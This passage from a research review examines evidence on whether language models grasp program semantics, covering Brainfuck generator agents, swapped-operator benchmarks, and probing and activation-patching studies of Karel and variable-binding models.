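def add_to(distance):
    return "[-" + ">" * distance + "+" + "<" * distance + "]"
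```

Calling `add_to(3)` gives `[->>>+<<<]`. The agent has to get this pattern right only once, and can then build longer procedures from it without counting arrows. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand to add two integers, and the program failed. It then wrote a generator that produced a 24,500-character program, which passed.

To measure how much generators helped, Sharma and colleagues prevented the two strongest agents from using them. When the agents had to write Brainfuck directly, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. GPT-5.4 had solved 5 in the original experiment, where it did not work as an agent.

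Even with a generator, a model still has to work out what each Brainfuck command does to the tape. GPT-5.4's results are good evidence that it could apply Brainfuck's rules, but weaker evidence that it could learn the rules of an unknown language, because Brainfuck is the best-known esoteric language and public code includes generators for it. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the languages were new to the models.

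Familiarity may also have helped, since the agents did most of the work in a common language. The choice of common language was not critical, however. GPT-5.4 solved 79 Brainfuck problems with generators in Python, 77 in JavaScript and 79 in Rust. Opus 4.6 solved 64, 63 and 55 respectively.

The team then tried to pass the technique on to weaker agents. Some received written advice to use a generator and reuse its parts. Others received the same advice and a small library of helper code, with functions for tasks such as decimal arithmetic but no solutions to the test problems. The table gives the number of Brainfuck problems solved out of 80.

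| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The library made Brainfuck much easier to write but no more common in the models' training data, and two of the three agents improved enormously. This is close to the experiment the original paper lacked, in which difficulty changes while rarity stays the same. It doesn't fully separate the two, because the library also contained working Brainfuck patterns that a model might not have known.

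Some of the improvement over the original experiment may have come from better instructions. The original paper's sample Shakespeare program sets a value with the line "You are 72", which the agents' reference card lists as invalid. Tools alone were not enough to produce the improvement. According to the project page, OpenAI's Codex scored only 13.8% on Brainfuck in an early agent test, and the three weakest agents in the later study did no better.

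Sharma and Chopra planned to add private problems from November 2026, which would make the benchmark useful for newer models. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026), a related test from that month, suggests how far such models have come. It uses a puzzle game whose players write programs for twelve tiny processors, each limited to fifteen lines of code. Even multiplication takes some work. Players have spent a decade making their solutions faster and shorter, and they publish the best ones on a leaderboard.

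Wincon gave 16 models the game and its manual but not the leaderboard. On 18 of 55 puzzles, the models found 133 new trade-offs between speed, processors used and number of instructions, including three outright speed records. The models may have learned tricks from published solutions during training, but they cannot have copied a program that improved on all of those solutions. Human players improved on most of the models' programs within days.

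### Swapped meanings and new symbols

Changing only what a language's symbols mean avoids most of the differences in difficulty between languages. In 2023, Miceli-Barone and colleagues began Python programs with the line `len, print = print, len`, which swaps the names of two built-in functions. The models tested usually preferred continuations that ignored the swap, and this preference was often stronger in larger models.

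*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more systematic test, PLSemanticsBench. The prompt contains a program in a small version of C and formal rules for what every operation does, and the model has to work out the final values of the program's variables. In one condition, common operators swap meanings, such as `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, and `==` with `!=`. In another, characters from the script of Caucasian Albanian, an extinct language, replace the operators and keywords.

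Take this program:

```
int n;
n = 8;
if (n > 4) { n = (n + 2); } else { n = (n * 2); };
```

With the usual meanings, the program adds 2 because 8 is greater than 4, and `n` ends as 10. With swapped meanings, `>` means "less than". Since 8 is not less than 4, the program takes the second branch, where `*` means division, and `n` ends as 4. A model that uses the usual meanings throughout will answer 10. One that applies the swapped arithmetic but reads `>` as usual will answer 6, and one that swaps only `>` will answer 16.

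With new symbols, here replaced by simple shapes, the program might look like this:

```
int n;
n ◆ 8;
▲ (n ◇ 4) { n ◆ (n ○ 2); } △ { n ◆ (n ● 2); };
```

The rules in the prompt define `◆` as assignment, `◇` as "greater than", `○` as addition and so on, so `n` ends as 10 again. A model has no habitual interpretation of `○`, so it has to use the rules. The layout still gives it some help, because a condition in brackets followed by two blocks looks like an ordinary `if` statement.

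When the meanings of familiar symbols are swapped, relying on their usual meanings leads to a specific wrong answer. New symbols only remove the help that the usual meanings would have given. A model that can use the rules but tends to fall back on the usual meanings should therefore do much worse with swapped meanings than with new symbols.

### Accuracy by condition

Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two formats. The small-step format breaks every calculation into its smallest steps, and the K format describes larger steps that replace one expression with another. The table gives percentage accuracy on 162 short programs that the team adapted from human-written solutions to coding problems. Among the first four columns of scores, those with rules use the small-step format. The last column uses K.

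| Model | No rules | Usual meanings | Swapped | New symbols | Swapped, K format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct answer | 32 | 25 | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with written reasoning | 75 | 77 | 2 | 48 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 32B) | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 | 21 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 | 41 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 97 |

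With the usual meanings, most of the models did almost as well when the prompt contained no rules, so high scores there do not show that a model followed the rules. The changed versions are a better test. New symbols can serve as a control for swapped ones, because they also require a model to use the rules but do not suggest a wrong answer. By this measure, habit lowered QwQ 32B's score by 79 points, o3-mini's by 32, GPT-5-mini's by 20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 2.

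The control is imperfect because the unfamiliar characters break into more tokens. This lengthened the typical short program from 81 to 142 tokens, which may itself have caused errors. If so, the difference between the two scores understates the effect of habit.

Writing out its reasoning made Llama much more accurate with the usual meanings and with new symbols, but did not help with swapped ones. In the swapped case, the model had apparently become better at running the program as if the symbols still had their usual meanings.

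The team checked separately whether the models could interpret the rules, as Wu and colleagues had done for arithmetic in other bases. A model had to choose the right description of a single rule from five options, or the right rule for a description. Most models got nearly everything right, even with swapped meanings, so an inability to read the notation probably does not explain the low scores on programs.

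A model that can explain a rule when asked may still overlook it among dozens of others. When operators' meanings were swapped, QwQ's accuracy was 7% with the small-step format and 71% with the K format, although the swaps were the same. If QwQ simply could not override the operators' usual meanings, the format should not have mattered so much. Perhaps the K format made the changes easier to notice. But o3-mini did better with the small-step format, so neither format was clearer for every model.

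The paper's title is too sweeping for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which followed swapped rules almost perfectly in both formats on short programs. It and the other strong models in the study date from 2025, so the large losses in the table are a poor guide to how current models perform.

### Longer programs and complete traces

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with swapped meanings when the programs were longer. The team also tested programs translated from C++ by a language model and programs generated at random by software. The table gives accuracy in per cent under the small-step rules for the usual meanings, swapped meanings and new symbols, in that order.

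| Programs | Median length | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 19 lines | 100 / 79 / 99 | 99 / 98 / 100 |
| Translated | 106 lines | 95 / 65 / 90 | 94 / 87 / 93 |
| Randomly generated | 794 lines | 55 / 17 / 23 | 69 / 39 / 47 |

On the translated programs, GPT-5-mini lost 30 points when symbols' meanings were swapped and only 5 when new symbols replaced them, so the habit of reading symbols with their usual meanings again seems to be the main problem. On the random programs, it lost 38 points from swapping and 32 from new symbols, so most of the drop came from the absence of familiar symbols rather than from a conflict with their usual meanings. Length may explain part of the 32-point drop, because the new symbols roughly doubled these programs to about 19,000 tokens.

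In the hardest task, a model had to list every rule that applied as a program ran and the values of the variables after each step. Only four of the eleven models got any of these traces completely right, even for the short programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 32% for the usual meanings, 35% for swapped meanings and 35% for new symbols. Neither change lowered its score, so being used to the usual meanings cannot explain why the task was hard for it.

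Requiring a complete trace is also a very strict test. The typical short program has 20 steps, and a model that got each step right 94.5% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 32% of such traces (0.945²⁰). The low scores could therefore come from a model that applies the rules correctly at nearly every step.

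## Evidence of program meaning inside a trained model

The tests so far measure a model's output, and more than one internal process can usually produce a right answer. Some researchers have instead examined the numbers a model computes while it writes a program. In one small model, trained only to predict text, these numbers contained information about what each command does. The finding is relevant to an older dispute about whether a model can learn meaning from text alone.

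### The dispute over text and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between form, such as marks on a page, and something outside language, usually what a speaker intends to communicate. In their best-known thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islanders and becomes very good at predicting their replies. It can stand in for one of them during small talk. But when the other is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected the word "stick" with any object.

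In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. The meaning of a Java program here is the function from its inputs to its outputs. They argue that the model could not run a program, since nothing in the text specifies what the symbols do.

One reply is that GitHub also contains unit tests, short checks such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`. Programmers mostly write checks that pass, so a model could infer what `=` does from many of them. Bender and Koller accept that unit tests supply part of the missing link between form and meaning, but only for a learner built to recognise and interpret them. They also exempt training on tasks such as semantic parsing, where the examples contain more than form, so their argument is about pre-training.

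*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) proves that checking whether pairs of expressions are equal is enough to learn meaning in some languages but not in others. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic, a learner that can make these checks can go through all possible expressions in a fixed order and represent each one by the first that equals it. For example, `2+6` and `5+3` would both be represented by `8`.

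This method fails once a name can stand for different things. In the proof's example, a function tests whether a number is less than a hidden constant M. Suppose the learner has checked numbers up to 1,000 and the result was always "true". M could be 1,001 or infinite, and no finite number of checks can rule out every such alternative. But the proof requires the learner to be right in every context, however large the numbers. A programmer limited to the same checks could not find M either, so the result is a poor guide to how much a model can learn in practice.

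### A model trained on grid-world programs

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested the reply about inputs and outputs. They used a subset of Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. The subset had five commands (`move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`) and no loops, conditions or variables.

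The researchers generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each on five random 8-by-8 grids. Each training text contained the five starting grids with their final grids, followed by the program. The researchers then trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch to predict this text, which never included the intermediate grids produced as a program ran.

In the test, the model received new pairs of grids and had to write a program that turned each starting grid into its final one. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs were correct. For the first half of training, accuracy stayed near 10% and the programs were repetitive. At one point the model always wrote `pickMarker` nine times. The programs then became more varied, while accuracy rose only to 25%. Most of the improvement came in the last quarter of training.

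### Reading the robot's state with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's internal activity, while the model itself stays fixed. Here the input to the probe was a list of 1,024 numbers, the average of the model's activity across its layers just before it wrote each command. The probe had to predict three things about the robot after that command: its direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies,

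score = (direction × position × obstacle)^(1/3).

For example, the most complex probe got 89.1%, 93.3% and 79.5% on these after the first command, which gives a score of 87%.

Over all commands, the simplest probe, which only takes weighted sums of the numbers, scored 63.2%. Probes with one and two hidden layers, which can compute more complicated functions, scored 79.1% and 82.3%. During the second half of training, the scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

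Guessing would get the obstacle right at least half the time, so these percentages are less impressive than they look. The simplest probe got the direction right only about half the time, so the model did not store the direction in an easily readable form.

Jin and Rinard considered whether the model might be recalling states from training. All the training programs had at least six commands, so the training text never included the result of a shorter one. Yet the probes also worked for the first five commands. The most complex probe's accuracy on position fell gradually, from 93.3% after one command to 74.9% after five, as expected if small errors built up.

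This does not rule out recall. A six-command program can leave the robot in the same place as a two-command one if the other four commands only handle markers. The model could then recall the shorter program's result, but only if it had learned that marker commands do not move the robot. Jin and Rinard found some signs of recall, especially for direction, and concluded that it coexists with inference from the commands' meanings.

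They also trained probes to predict later states, and took the probes' success as evidence that the model's activity reflects commands it has not yet written. This evidence is thin, because predicting no change from the robot's true current state would be right 83.9% of the time for the next command, while the best probe scored 79.2%. Two commands ahead, the probe beat this baseline by less than two percentage points. The comparison is harsh, though, since the baseline assumes perfect knowledge of the current state.

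### Changing what the commands mean

A high score might also reflect what the probe learned, because the probe is trained on the right answers. The model's activity could contain only the starting grid and the commands so far, and the probe could have learned to carry them out. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Jin compares the probe to a forensic analyst who might find a record of the robot's movements, or might find only the instructions and work out the movements from them.

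To separate these possibilities, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean but kept the programs and the model's activity the same. Thimmaiah and colleagues gave models new meanings to test their behaviour, but Jin and Rinard changed only the states that the probe had to predict, so the model never received the new meanings. In one version, left and right turns swap. In the other, all five commands change: `pickMarker` and `turnLeft` turn the robot right, `putMarker` and `move` turn it left, and `turnRight` moves it forward.

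Take a robot that faces north on an open grid, and the program `turnRight`, `move`.

| Meanings | After `turnRight` | After `move` |
|---|---|---|
| True | Faces east | One square east, facing east |
| Left and right swapped | Faces west | One square west, facing west |
| All five changed | One square north, facing north | One square north, facing west |

Jin and Rinard then trained new probes to predict the altered states. If the model's activity contained only the grid and the commands, a probe should learn the new rules as easily as the true ones. But if the activity already contained the true states, the original probe could read them directly, while a new probe would have to convert them or work out the altered states some other way. Lower scores under the changed meanings would therefore suggest that the model had at least partly computed the true states itself. The table gives the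 scores in per cent.

| Probe | True meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the changed meanings. Swapping left and right reduced performance only slightly, which makes sense because the robot's new path is mostly a mirror image of the old one and so is easy to derive from it.

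The relevant evidence is the difference between the scores, not the 82.3% itself. The most complex probe still scored 76.1% on altered states that the model would not be expected to represent, so the probe itself can account for much of a high score. The difference is not an exact measure of the model's contribution, because a capable probe can convert true states into altered ones.

### A fairer version of the control

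The most detailed criticism comes from the same researchers' *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024), which identifies two faults in their original control. First, changing the meanings of all five commands makes the task harder. The marker commands do not affect the robot's position or direction under the true meanings, but they turn it under the new ones. A probe could therefore do worse because it has more turns to follow.

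Second, the prompt included the final grids, which were produced using the true meanings. This could help a probe for the true states more than a probe for the altered states.

Another test in the original paper suggests that the second fault mattered. When the researchers replaced the final grids with empty ones and supplied the program, the loss from swapping left and right almost disappeared. For the state one command back, it fell from 1.7–4.5 points to 0.1–0.7 points. The loss from changing all five commands was still 5–15 points, but the first fault could explain some of that.

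The follow-up corrects both faults. Its probes used random programs, with a copy of the starting grid in place of the final one. The new meanings were only a reshuffling of the three commands that move or turn the robot: `turnRight` turned it left, `turnLeft` moved it forward and `move` turned it right. Since all the commands were equally common, this is the same language with three labels exchanged, and its states are exactly as hard to work out as the original's.

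The probes still did worse with the changed meanings. The table gives approximate figures for the probes with one and two hidden layers.

| Robot's state after | In training text as a final grid? | Score, true meanings | Loss, changed meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 commands | Yes | 48%, 51% | 12, 15 points |
| 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 commands | No | 52%, 58% | 4, 7 points |

The losses of 12 and 15 points are good evidence that the model had learned something about what the commands do. For states that never appeared in training, the probe scores were higher but the losses were smaller, so the evidence that the model represented those states is modest. The probe scores alone would have made that evidence look strong.

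Swapping only left and right produced no loss on average. Jin and Rinard attribute this to the similarity of the mirrored paths and argue that one positive result from a fair control is enough. That seems reasonable, since a probe can easily mirror a path. Swapping `move` and `turnLeft` produced almost the same losses as the main version.

### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Information can be present in a model without affecting what it writes. Rinard told MIT News that the experiments were not designed to show whether the model uses its representation of the grid to solve the problems. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models reason about code, points out that an external probe may be able to decode an answer that the rest of the model cannot.

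Activation patching is a stronger method. The experimenter copies part of a model's activity from one run into another and checks whether the output changes accordingly. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes this as a way to find the representations that play a causal role.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, applied it to a model with 38 million parameters that they had trained on short programs. Shortened, one of their examples is

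```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of `z`. The real programs had 17 lines, including many irrelevant assignments, with up to four steps between the variable and its number. The trained model gave the correct value for over 99.9% of new programs.

For the patching test, the researchers ran the same program with a different number in the first line, say 3, and copied the activity at one position into the original run. If the model then answered 3, that position carried the value the model was using. In most cases, the value moved from line to line along the chain of assignments, as it would if the model were following the references. The method did not trace the longest chains all the way.

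For a long period of training, the model was right 56% of the time, mainly by giving the number in the first or second line, where the longer chains tended to start. That score could have been mistaken for partial understanding of variables. The final, nearly perfect model used a general method but kept part of the shortcut, often moving the number in the first line directly to the answer position.

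### From small models to large ones

Jin and Rinard trained a small model only on texts they had generated, so they could be sure that the intermediate grids were missing. This avoids the main problem with commercial models, whose training corpus is unknown. Their model had only the ordinary training objective, so their result counts against the claim that a developer must equip a learner to interpret inputs and outputs.

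The Karel experiment does not refute the Java thought experiment, in which the text contains no inputs or outputs. In the Karel corpus, five pairs of input and output grids came before every program, which is far more help than ordinary code provides. The states of a grid can also be written out completely as text. The same is true of a database, so the experiment is relevant to whether a model can learn what SQL does, but not to whether it can connect "Skype" with the actual product.

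The model also had little to gain from recitation, because the programs were random and the same grids would almost never occur twice. Public code is full of repeated programs and helpful names, so a large model has more shortcuts available. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, argues that models appear to track a program's state only because of statistical regularities in code, without really simulating its execution. The Karel result suggests that this contrast is too sharp, because the Karel model also learned from regularities in text and came to represent some of the states as a result.

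More direct evidence about pre-trained models comes from Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, who probed five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They used eleven roles that a variable can have in a program, such as adding up values or keeping the best value so far. In this code, `min` has the second role:

```
for x in arr:
    if x < min:
        min = x
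```

If the `if` line is deleted and `min = x` always runs, the variable holds the latest value, although its name and most of the code are the same. The team tested the probes on 1,698 edits that removed a variable's role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs. A simple classifier that used only short runs of characters in the code reached 75%, so surface patterns explain much of the result but probably not all of it. Giving the variable a neutral name made little difference.

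The probes were much worse at detecting whether a role was present, and they still assigned the old role to about 70% of the edited variables. The team also tried to change the models' programs by adding or removing the activity associated with a role. This often changed the roles in the code, but the resulting code was usually incorrect. When the team counted only changes that passed the tests, this method did not clearly outperform random alterations. The models' activity contains information about what variables do, but this experiment provides little evidence that the models use that information in the form the probes found.

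*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports more success with whole strategies. Copying a model's activity from one prompt to another could change the program it wrote, often into exactly the program it would have written if asked for the other strategy. Copying between programming languages sometimes carried over the style as well, as when a Java program iterated in the manner of Haskell. These representations affect the output and partly carry over between notations, but they concern the choice of strategy, which is different from tracking what a program does at each step.

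For query languages, the closest work is *TinySQL* (2025), which provides simple generated questions and small models trained on them. Its analysis suggests that early layers represent the information requested, middle layers identify the tables and columns, and later layers assemble the SQL. The analysis covers how a model builds a query but does not test whether the model represents what the query would return. A test closer to the Karel experiment would probe for the rows that remain after each condition, then train new probes to predict the rows that would remain if the meanings of `<` and `>` were swapped.
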